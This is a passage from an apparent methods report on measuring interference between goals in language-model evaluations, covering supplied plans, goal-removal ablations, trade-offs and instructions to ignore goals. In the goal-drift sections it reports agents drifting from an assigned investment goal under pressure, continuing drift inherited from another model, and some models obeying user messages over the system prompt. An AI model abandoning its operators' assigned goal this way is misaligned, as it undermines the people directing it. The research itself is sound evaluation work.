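In the ordinary condition, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and o4-mini 42%. Without the user, GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini 25. Both models also did better with the plan than in the ordinary condition, and the plan helped o4-mini more. Barres and colleagues conclude that communicating and coordinating with the user is a major obstacle, separate from reasoning.

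But in the no-user condition, the agent also received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success, whereas in the ordinary condition it had to learn about the problem from the customer. The 18- and 25-point differences therefore include the effect of this information. Giving the agent the same ticket in the ordinary condition would separate that effect from the effect of communicating with the customer.

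Long tasks were difficult with or without a user. As the number of actions grew, scores fell in both conditions, and the advantage of working without a user shrank from 30–40 points to less than 20. In the given-plan condition, even an agent that executed the plan perfectly might not solve every task, because the simulated customer sometimes makes mistakes. Human reviewers found customer errors that made success impossible in 3 of 50 conversations.

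### When correct help lowers the score

The second assumption, that a model can use a result it did not produce, fails more clearly. When Mishra and colleagues gave the correct notes and labels to versions of the same four models that lacked the special training, most scores fell. Supplying the conflict label alone lowered the score for supported and cited claims by 0.238. The label was as correct as it had been for the trained models, but only they had learned to use such a label as a step towards an answer.

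Barres and colleagues saw a smaller reversal when they rewrote the agent's policy document to include a detailed workflow for each type of problem. The new version slightly raised scores in the ordinary and no-user conditions, but lowered them for both models when the agent already had the full plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that the two sets of instructions confused the agent.

The largest loss comes from Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *InnovatorBench*. Their 20 tasks ask an agent to improve on published research about language models, for example by designing a better training objective. The scoring places a simple baseline near 0 and the published solution near 80. In one experiment, the agent received a hint that described the published solution right after the task description. Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed the hint would gain about 80%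 of the score. They ran this experiment with only one model, Claude Sonnet 4:

| Research area | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

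The hint helped in loss design and reward design, where Wu and colleagues think finding the right idea is the hard part. It did not help in the three areas that involve data, and they attribute this to the agent's programming. Without the hint, the agent chose simpler methods that it could implement, but with the hint it attempted the published method and made mistakes in the training and inference scripts.

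If this explanation is right, the hint replaced a modest plan that suited the agent's abilities with a better plan that was too hard for it to execute. Planning and execution were then not separable, because how hard execution was depended on the plan. A lower score after the insertion would show only that the agent couldn't execute this particular plan, not that it plans well. The explanation is only an interpretation of the results, though, and each row of the table depends on just a few tasks, because the 20 tasks are spread over six areas. In data construction and scaffold construction, the agent also worked for little more than half as long with the hint, so it may have stopped too early.

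An agent may also fail to follow a plan in its prompt. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary loop of reasoning and acting. A program checked whether the agent completed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Across four benchmarks, the agents did so in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On a web-browsing benchmark, Qwen3.6 followed 66% of its shortest plans but only 5% of those with more than ten steps.

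These were the models' own plans, so the figures may not apply to plans an experimenter supplies. Departing from a plan can also be sensible if the plan was bad. Oota and colleagues found that software that forced the agent to follow the structure of its plan raised success from 48% to 92% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. But the most successful structure involved trying several plans and keeping the most promising result, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

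An experimenter who supplies a plan therefore needs a manipulation check, which here means measuring whether the model followed the plan. For the booking assistant, this could be the share of tasks where the log shows a total for every offer. If the score stays at 62% after the experimenter states the method, but the assistant worked out the totals in only a third of the tasks, the experiment has hardly tested how well the assistant carries out that method.

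### The dispute over puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) report the best-known case in which giving models help did not improve their results. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 8 disks take 255. The models had to list every move.

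Accuracy fell to almost nothing when the puzzles exceeded a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same size. Since following an algorithm should be much easier than discovering one, they took this as evidence that the models are limited in carrying out logical steps.

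Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures were mainly due to the experiment's design. One objection is that some solutions were too long for most of the models, which were limited to 64,000 tokens, the chunks of text in which a model writes. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the models still scored zero for not finding one.

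Lawsen also changed the form of the answer by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for a firm statistical result.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The collapse remained because it began with much smaller puzzles. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the token limit. Lawsen's alternative explanation is that models choose to cut long answers short, and one model did write that it was doing so. But with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, and abbreviating an answer would omit moves rather than introduce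 a wrong one. In River Crossing, models already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues ran two further tests in response to critics. The first checked whether models failed because writing a long list gives them many chances to pick a wrong token at random. With this randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with it on. The second repeated the algorithm test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions, in case the models had already memorised the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. Supplying the algorithm again made no meaningful difference. Both tests come from one side of the dispute, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

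Lawsen's programs suggest that the models already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, in which case the algorithm in the prompt gave them no new information. Sinha and colleagues make a similar argument, pointing out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong. If the trouble lay in execution, we should expect the score to stay the same when the algorithm is supplied. The Checker Jumping result is harder to dismiss this way, since nobody has shown that the models knew that algorithm beforehand, but interpreting it still depends on assuming that they followed the algorithm once they had it.

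A small, constant chance of error per move can't explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 95% over 31 moves, the same accuracy per move would solve 66% of the eight-disk puzzles, but the model solved close to none. The error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles grew. Self-conditioning might be the reason. Sinha and colleagues found no sign of it in thinking models when the errors were in earlier turns of a conversation, but they didn't test errors within one long response, and the models solving these puzzles wrote out their moves in one long response.

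The unsolvable puzzles and the output limit therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not the collapse itself. The results still show that these models could not reliably write out a long solution, even when given the algorithm. They do not establish the broader claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning, because a model can understand a method and still make a mistake when applying it hundreds of times. The number of steps a model can manage has also changed quickly. GPT-5's 2,176 additions outnumber the 2,047 moves an 11-disk puzzle requires, although tracking three pegs is harder than keeping one total.

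## Removing a competing goal from the task

The goal-removal effect is the gain in the primary score, Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), from deleting the secondary goal (in the booking example, the summary) and changing nothing else.

If removing the second goal raises the score, that suggests the goal was hurting the assistant's performance on the first. Whether the assistant could have avoided this depends on whether both goals can be fully met together.

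### Running the ablation

The experimenter first finds every place where the secondary goal appears. The prompt includes an instruction to write a summary, but the booking software may also require text in the summary box before it confirms a trip, and the prompt's worked examples may all end with a summary. If any of these remain, the assistant may keep writing summaries.

Nothing should replace the deleted text. Adding "Concentrate on finding the best trip" would give the model new help, and telling it to ignore the summary would still mention the competing goal.

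The checker then scores the trips as before. Suppose the assistant books the best trip in 84 of the 200 tasks, or 42%. The goal-removal effect is 42% − 36% = 6 percentage points, much smaller than the 26 points from stating the value of time.

Suppose also that the assistant gained 20 tasks and lost 8. If the summary made no difference, each task whose result changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the effect is probably real. It may still come from the shorter prompt rather than the missing goal. Ruling that out requires a separate control.

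The manipulation check is to count how often the assistant still wrote a summary after the request was deleted. If it did so in most tasks, the competing goal was not really removed, and the 6 points may understate how much writing the summary lowers the score.

Removing the competing goal can also lower the score. Writing the summary might make the assistant restate each price and travel time and notice a mistake before booking.

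### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose the benchmark gave a point only when the assistant both booked the best trip and wrote a correct summary. If the assistant wrote 90% of summaries correctly, and its errors on the two goals were independent, it would score 0.36 × 0.90 = 32.4%. Dropping the summary from the scoring would raise this to 36% even if the assistant behaved as before. The goal-removal effect uses only the primary score, so it excludes increases that come only from this change in scoring.

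*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 14 models on 1,245 conversations in which a user asks for a piece of writing and adds one to three rules about its form. A program checks the final response, and the model passes only if it follows every rule. In one conversation, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the conversation's other rule and got two of the three links right, but it failed the whole task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

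| Rules in the task | Tasks passed | Individual rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 37.6% |

The share of tasks passed falls by almost two-thirds, but the models follow each rule about as often as before. Multiplying the per-rule rates is enough to produce this pattern, because a model passes a task only if it follows every rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, followed 60.5% of the rules in the three-rule tasks. If its failures were independent, it would pass 0.605³ = 22% of those tasks. It passed 31.6%.

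All the models scored higher than this kind of prediction, by an average of 3.0 points with two rules and 6.0 points with three. Xu and colleagues think this is because some tasks make all their rules hard to follow, so the failures cluster in those tasks. When failures cluster, fewer tasks fail than if the same number of failures were spread evenly.

These results give no sign that one rule makes another harder to follow, but the effect could still exist. The one-rule and three-rule tasks differ in more than the number of rules, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a rule is removed from a task. Xu and colleagues also gave a strong model up to eight attempts at each task and kept only the tasks where at least one attempt followed every rule. A very hard rule is more likely to pass this filter alone than alongside two others. The rules in the longer lists may therefore be easier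 on average, which could hide a drop in how often models follow a given rule when others are added.

The filter does help with diagnosis. Some response satisfied all the rules when the task was built, so a failure can't be blamed on contradictory rules.

### When each rule becomes harder to follow

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that the rate for each rule does fall. She tested 15 models with 1 to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 types such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. With k rules, the average rate at which models followed each one was close to

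72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

This gives about 41% for eight rules. The models followed all eight in only 5.7% of tasks.

Harder rules don't seem to explain the decline. Vasileva compared how often models followed each rule in isolation, and the rules in the long lists were no harder than those in the short ones. Her formula predicts a fall from 72% to 61% between one rule and three, which is small enough that the filter used by Xu and colleagues could have hidden it.

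Vasileva nevertheless concludes that interference between pairs of rules does not drive the collapse. Her evidence is that failures on different rules are almost uncorrelated. The average correlation across 601 pairs was 0.067, and the highest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences.

But a correlation between failures can't show whether adding one rule makes another harder to follow. Suppose that adding a word limit lowers a model's success at an acrostic from 90% to 50%, whether or not the model keeps to the limit. Failures on the two rules would then be uncorrelated, even though the word limit caused the drop. To detect this effect, an experimenter has to compare acrostic scores with and without the word limit.

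The falling rate for each rule is better evidence on this question. It suggests interference, which here means that performance on one goal falls because others are present, even though all could be met. The remaining doubt is whether all could be met. Vasileva used a program to reject contradictory combinations, which removed about 98% of the candidates with 12 rules, but a combination that passes this check may still leave very little room for a good response.

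### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

Some goals conflict so directly that no agent could satisfy both. Vasileva included 444 tasks with such goals. One required the model to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". Removing either rule would make the other easy to follow, so the goal-removal effect would be large, but it wouldn't be evidence of a weakness in the model.

Most conflicts are less absolute. Suppose the booking assistant's second goal is to keep emissions low, instead of to write a summary. To keep missing information out of the comparison, suppose also that the prompt states the user's value of time. One task might offer these trips to a user who values an hour at $40:

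| Offer | Price | Hours | Price plus value of time | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | $230 | 4 | $390 | 160 kg |
| Train | $140 | 7 | $420 | 40 kg |
| Flight with a stop | $170 | 6.5 | $430 | 190 kg |

The direct flight is best for the user and the train is best for emissions, so the assistant has to trade one against the other. Booking the train leaves the user $30 worse off but saves 120 kg of emissions. The flight with a stop is worse than both other offers for the user and for emissions, so the user's loss from booking it brings no reduction in emissions.

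The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable outcomes for which no other achievable outcome does better on one goal and at least as well on the other. Here, the direct flight and the train are on the frontier, and the flight with a stop falls short of it. Moving along the frontier is a trade-off between the goals, while a result short of the frontier includes some avoidable loss.

The same idea applies to scores over the whole benchmark. Suppose one offer is best for both the user and emissions in 120 of the 200 tasks, and the goals conflict in the other 80. Let p be the share of tasks in which the assistant books the best trip for the user, and e the share in which it books the trip with the lowest emissions. A booking can count towards both shares when the goals agree, but towards only one when they conflict, so p + e is at most (120 + 120 + 80) / 200 = 1.6. The frontier is the line p +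 e = 1.6, with p between 0.6 and 1.

Now compare two assistants, A and B:

| | Right offer when the goals agree (120 tasks) | Choices when the goals conflict (80 tasks) | Best trip for the user | Lowest emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 20 for the user, 60 for emissions | 70% | 90% |
| B | 80 | 20 for the user, 60 for emissions | 50% | 70% |

Suppose both assistants book the best trip in all 200 tasks once the experimenter removes the emissions goal. The goal-removal effect is then 30 points for A and 50 for B. A's entire loss comes from the 60 tasks where it put emissions first, so that loss is a trade-off. B lost those 60 tasks and another 40 where one offer was best for both goals but B booked a different one. The loss on those 40 tasks, which is 20 points, is interference.

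The experimenter can make this split for any benchmark where they can determine which tasks allow both goals to be met. Otherwise, the effect of removing a goal combines the two kinds of loss.

### Testing each goal alone

Fish and colleagues used single-goal runs to help interpret their litmus tests. In one test, Efficiency versus Equality, the model assigns tasks to workers over repeated rounds. The litmus score measures how the model trades off efficiency against equality.

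They also calculate a competency score by running the model on the same task, or a very similar one, with a single well-defined goal in place of the conflicting ones. In their test of choosing between money now and money later, they set that goal by stating the user's interest rate.

The competency score keeps researchers from mistaking inability for preference. If a model can't find an efficient assignment even when efficiency is its only goal, an inefficient assignment is no evidence that it prefers equality. Fish and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work, including a pricing study in which a model had to show that it could find the most profitable price on its own before the researchers studied how it priced against other models.

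A separate reliability score measures how consistent the model's choices are. Across the three litmus tests, the vast majority of recent models scored high on both competency and reliability. Fish and colleagues consider a litmus score meaningful only if both of these scores are high, and they take these results as evidence that the models' choices are meaningful.

High competency is necessary but not sufficient, however, because a model that can pursue a single goal may still make mistakes when it has two. Assistant B books the best trip every time when that is its only goal. Suppose it also finds the trip with the lowest emissions every time when asked only for that. Its competency would be perfect on both goals, yet it makes 40 needless mistakes when it has to consider them together. If it made the same mistakes on every run, its reliability would also be high.

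The litmus score wouldn't reveal these mistakes either, because it reduces a result on two goals to one number. Suppose the score for the booking assistants were the difference between their two shares. A and B would both score 20 points in favour of emissions, and a reader would conclude that they had made the same choice. This is correct for the 80 tasks where the goals conflict. But A and B differ only in their distance from the frontier, and the score doesn't measure that distance.

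Fish and colleagues have some evidence that the litmus score reflects a real tendency. Models that leaned towards equality also showed more bias towards the US Democratic Party in two political bias evaluations that other groups ran. This would be unlikely if the assignments were mostly errors. Still, a model can have a real preference and also make avoidable mistakes, as B does.

A fuller report would give the model's result on each goal next to the best achievable combinations of results. This should be feasible for litmus tests, since the environments are artificial and their designers know the underlying parameters.

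### One level to control or two

Interference is easier to identify when the goals are independent, because a trade-off is then impossible. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, built a pair of tasks that come close to this. In the simpler one, a model has to keep a single level near a target for 100 steps. On each step, the level changes by a random amount between −5 and 3, and the model chooses how much to add:

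new level = old level + amount added + random change.

The model earns a point for each unit it adds. If the level is more than ten units from the target, the model loses ten points for each unit of that distance. Its input shows these rewards and penalties separately, along with the full history of the run.

The second task has two levels, each with its own target and random changes. The levels don't affect each other, and the model chooses a separate amount for each. A model that can control one level could therefore control both by applying the same method to each.

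Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both largely succeeded with one level. With two, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then neglected one level or pushed it far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added ever larger amounts to the second level. On step 98, it added 320 units when that level was already more than 10,000 too high, so it gained 320 points but lost more than 100,000.

When a level is too high, the only remedy is to add nothing and wait. The models had waited without difficulty when there was only one level, which counts against an explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose considered, that the models were unable to wait.

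This is fairly direct evidence of avoidable loss, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model only ten times per task, found the failures by reading logs, and reported no overall scores. Some runs succeeded throughout. The logs of the two-level task also show random changes from −7 to 5, so that task was noisier as well as having another goal. The extra noise could explain some small misses, but hardly an error of 10,000. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may not fail this way.

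Reaching the frontier isn't always enough, as another of their tasks shows. The model divides up to ten units per step between two totals, which start at 110 and 120. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon began giving nearly every unit to the first total and finished with 1,076 and 154. It had used every available unit, so neither total could have been higher without lowering the other. But this was a bad trade-off, because the reward for adding to a total shrinks as the total grows, and there is a penalty for imbalance between the totals.

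### Removing a goal from training

An experimenter can also remove a goal from the rewards used in training. Unlike the booking experiment, this changes the model, so it tests whether learning to pursue one goal made the model worse at another.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a high reward. The three rewards were for the right answer (accuracy), an answer with visible steps (clarity), and a response shorter than the average of all the model's training responses so far (conciseness).

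When they trained the model on all three with equal weights, accuracy rose at first and then fell. This could have been a side effect of reinforcement learning, which is often unstable, so they also trained the model on each reward separately:

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from highest accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
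| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only reward and by 0.141 when it was one of three. Lu and Jiang conclude that most of the fall came from training on the goals together. Comparing these falls understates the difference, because joint training also reached a lower peak, about 0.50 against 0.59. Final accuracy was 0.535 with the single reward and 0.359 with all three, so removing the competing goals raised it by 0.176.

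They call the loss "cross-objective interference", but use the term more broadly than this report does. By their definition, interference occurs when the score for one goal falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than random variation, while the score for another goal improves. The definition doesn't require the loss to be avoidable, so it includes unavoidable trade-offs.

Some of this loss may well be a trade-off between accuracy and brevity. The jointly trained model wrote 113 tokens per response, less than a quarter of the length it used when trained on accuracy alone. A small model may be unable to solve as many problems in so few tokens. The conciseness reward also becomes harder to earn during training, because shorter responses lower the average that later ones have to beat.

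Other runs support this explanation. Lu and Jiang developed a method, COVER, that gives more weight to goals that seem neglected during training. In a separate set of runs, COVER's strongest setting raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but lengthened responses from 116 to 189 tokens. They acknowledge that the method protects accuracy but makes responses less concise. A larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved in accuracy and clarity while its responses became shorter, though they were still about 650 tokens long.

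To separate the two kinds of loss, an experimenter would need to know how accurate the small model can be at 113 tokens. Training it for accuracy with a fixed 113-token limit would give an estimate. If it then scored well above 0.359, that would mean the joint training had caused avoidable loss.

Lu and Jiang also derive a formula for how a second reward can do harm. Let a be the accuracy reward and S the total reward. After one small training step of size η,

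change in average accuracy ≈ η × Cov(a, S),

where the covariance, averaged over problems, measures whether the model's more accurate responses to a problem also tend to have higher total rewards. With only accuracy and conciseness, the total is S = w₁a + w₂c, where c is the conciseness reward and the weights are positive. Then

Cov(a, S) = w₁Var(a) + w₂Cov(a, c).

The first term cannot be negative, but the second is negative if shorter responses are more often wrong. If the second outweighs the first, the step lowers accuracy. Removing the conciseness reward leaves only the first term.

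This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't explain the fall in the table. The covariance with the total reward was negative for fewer than 1% of the mathematics problems, so the formula predicts that accuracy would keep rising. Lu and Jiang say the mismatch arises because the formula describes only a single small step. The formula's prediction was better on a test of following instructions. The covariance for helpfulness, which they measured by length up to 150 words, was negative for about 42% of those prompts, and helpfulness fell slightly.

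The experiment also doesn't show which of the two secondary goals lowered accuracy, because the accuracy-only run removed both clarity and conciseness. The short responses suggest that conciseness was responsible, but the model trained on clarity alone also ended with low accuracy. Training one model on accuracy and clarity, and another on accuracy and conciseness, would show how much each secondary goal lowers accuracy.

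## Telling the model to ignore a goal that remains in view

Deleting a goal can require rebuilding part of the benchmark. If the booking software shows a warning whenever its summary box is empty, the experimenter has to change the software too. The assistant then has different tools as well as one fewer goal.

Evaluators often avoid this by adding a sentence such as "Ignore the request for a summary" and leaving the software, its messages and the rest of the prompt as they were in the baseline.

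The drawback is that the summary remains in view. The prompt now mentions it twice and still includes the warning about the empty box. The assistant also has one more instruction to follow, which contradicts an earlier one.

### Reading the result

The primary score means little until the experimenter knows whether the assistant complied. Here are three possible results for the 200 booking tasks:

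| Summaries still written | Best trip booked | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 (42%) | Writing the summary was lowering the score |
| 6 | 72 (36%) | Writing the summary was doing little or no harm |
| 188 | 72 (36%) | Nothing about interference |

The last two rows have the same primary score, so an experimenter who looked only at the bookings couldn't tell them apart.

Even when the assistant complies, an unchanged score doesn't rule out interference, because the request is still in the prompt and could distract the assistant even if it writes nothing in response. A higher score could also come from the added sentence drawing attention back to the booking. That explanation would be likely if the score rose while the assistant kept writing summaries.

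The assistant may also comply only partly. Suppose it still writes 100 of the 200 summaries and books the best trip in 78 tasks, or 39%. The gain is 3 points, but the assistant skipped the summary in only half of the tasks. If it wrote every summary in the baseline, and the instruction affects bookings only by stopping summaries, the average gain in the tasks where it stopped is 3 / 0.5 = 6 points, the same as the gain from deleting the summary.

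Comparing the 100 tasks that have a summary with the 100 that don't would be a mistake, because the assistant's behaviour determined which tasks have one. It may have skipped the summary mostly when the booking was easy.

### Checking whether the model complied

The most direct manipulation check is to keep scoring the ignored goal, but a model that ignores a goal can still score above zero on it. In the version of the example where the second goal was low emissions, one offer was best for both the user and emissions in 120 of the 200 tasks, so an assistant that always booked the best trip for the user would still book the trip with the lowest emissions 60% of the time. The experimenter should compare the emissions score with the score from a run without that goal, or look only at the 80 tasks where the goals conflict.

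Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, made this kind of comparison in a simulated investment fund. The agent had one assigned goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles pushed it towards a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. Each stock served only one of the two goals. They measured the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, both with and without this pressure. The drift score is how far the share fell under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

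This design makes compliance easy to measure, because money spent on one goal can't be spent on the other. But this also means that any loss from serving the competing goal is a trade-off, so the design can't detect interference.

The experimenter should also count the actions the model spends on the goal it was told to ignore. The booking assistant might draft a summary and revise it twice but never submit it, so it would score zero on the summary after doing most of the work. The experimenter could find those drafts in the log, and in the investment simulation could count how often the agent looked up a company's emissions.

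A model's written reasoning can help explain these measurements, but it doesn't prove that the model complied. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with newer models. In one run, Qwen3-235B first had to cut emissions and then had to maximise profit while ignoring emissions. After the switch, it wrote that environmental considerations were not its responsibility and named two low-emission stocks as a drag on returns, but it kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

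The model's reasoning suggests that it had complied, but its portfolio alone would suggest that it was still pursuing low emissions. Together, they suggest that it had dropped the old goal but misunderstood what it was allowed to sell, even though the prompt had said that it could sell earlier investments.

Asking the model for its goal has the same weakness. Arike and colleagues asked at the end of each run, and the answers largely matched the agents' investments. But Menon and colleagues found that several newer models identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it fully.

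### How well such instructions work

An early test used irrelevant facts instead of competing goals. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of their school arithmetic problems. A problem about Jessica's age, for example, gained a sentence about the age of Claire's father. With worked reasoning in the prompt, an OpenAI model of the time solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Telling it to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its score on the altered problems to 77.8%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss.

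The new text also included the sentence "Solve grade school math problems." Shi and colleagues tried that sentence alone and found no significant improvement, so the gain came from the permission to ignore irrelevant information. But the model still had to work out which sentence was irrelevant. With an instruction to ignore the summary, it doesn't have to.

A model told to ignore something specific may still be influenced by it, as research on anchoring shows. Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a prompt that presents an expert's answer as a hint and tells the model to ignore it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) report in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that this prompt did not fully remove the effect.

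Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a random number below 4, presented as the score from an earlier evaluation. Seven of the models gave lower grades on average when they saw this score, and GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.41 points. Warning the model to disregard the earlier evaluation did not reduce this anchoring effect. However, they tested the warning on only one combination of model and grading task, and it did improve accuracy in a separate experiment with data from industry. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that no remedy removed anchoring completely, although reasoning helped most.

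Goals may be easier to ignore than numbers, because pursuing a goal usually requires actions that the model can choose not to take. The investment experiments give some support for this. When the prompt stated only that the goal was profit, the four models Arike and colleagues tested had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. The scores fell significantly for every model when the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal", that the agent should spend its whole budget on it, and that it should completely ignore emissions. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the instruction to ignore emissions, because all three statements were added at once.

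Menon and colleagues kept these instructions and added a line about selling old investments. Apart from GPT-4o mini, an older model, the agents showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. Most were less reliable when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, although their prompt still included the instruction to ignore emissions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

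An instruction to ignore a goal can therefore fail when the rest of the context shows a model pursuing that goal. In the booking prompt, leftover worked examples might do this.

The position of the instruction also matters. In another test, Menon and colleagues put the profit goal in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, and asked for low emissions in the user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. If an experimenter puts "ignore the summary" in the system prompt but leaves "write a summary" in the user message, some models may likewise follow the user and write the summary.

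Training also affects how well a model handles such conflicts. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, trained two small models on 9,544 pairs of competing instructions. In one pair, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The researchers then measured

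conflict resistance = score with a competing request / score without one

on four other benchmarks. The training raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it.

Two models could therefore respond differently to "ignore the summary" because one is better at setting requests aside, even if the summary interferes equally with both. If we use the score after deletion as the score without a competing request, the ratio for the booking assistant would be 39% / 42%, or 93%. The experimenter still has to count the summaries to tell whether the missing 7% comes from summaries the assistant still wrote or from the distraction of seeing the request.

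### When naming something makes it more prominent

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested for a similar effect in nine open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. The prompts gave a topic and a word to avoid, followed by filler text of varying length. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a very long filler. The effect was strongest when the filler was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the largest models tested, showed little or no such effect.

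This comparison can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. Language models often repeat words that have just appeared, so "Do mention the Eiffel Tower" might have raised the probability at least as much. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) made a more useful comparison. It measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activity, and found that recovery was easiest when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when it told the model to suppress the concept, and much harder when it left the concept out.

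Telling the model to suppress a concept did reduce the concept's presence overall, but far less than leaving it out. This is a reason to prefer deleting the competing goal, but it isn't evidence that the model's behaviour suffers if the goal stays, because a model can represent a summary internally without writing one or booking a worse trip.

Telling a model to avoid something may do more harm when that thing is closely related to the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studied models that write out the reasoning for an answer they already have. Telling them not to reveal the answer tied their reasoning more closely to it, and giving them a structure to follow worked better. The paper suggests that a model has to keep the answer in mind to avoid revealing it, but this is an interpretation of the results.

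For the booking assistant, the equivalent would be "Book the trip and then stop," which doesn't mention the summary. This wording has its own problem, because it could help the assistant in other ways, such as by discouraging it from changing a correct booking.

### An added sentence that changed almost nothing

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues added an instruction telling models to use their own stated confidence, which the models already had. The instruction had almost no effect, and the researchers drew a strong conclusion from that.

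Ten models answered questions or abstained. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining earned zero. The prompt stated λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

c − λ(1 − c),

which is positive only when c > λ / (1 + λ). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and more than 99% confident when the penalty is 100.

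The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence was 51%, yet only 19% of its decisions were consistent with that confidence.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to use this confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, to avoid the penalty. Abstention rates and the quality of the decisions hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the models have a "deep behavioral prior", a built-in tendency to answer, which simple prompting cannot easily override.

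The result does count against one simple explanation, that the models would have abstained sensibly if only someone had reminded them to consult their confidence. It doesn't establish a deep tendency to answer, because several other explanations predict the same result:

| Possible explanation | Further test |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't work out how confident it needs to be | State the threshold: "Abstain if your confidence is below 91%" |
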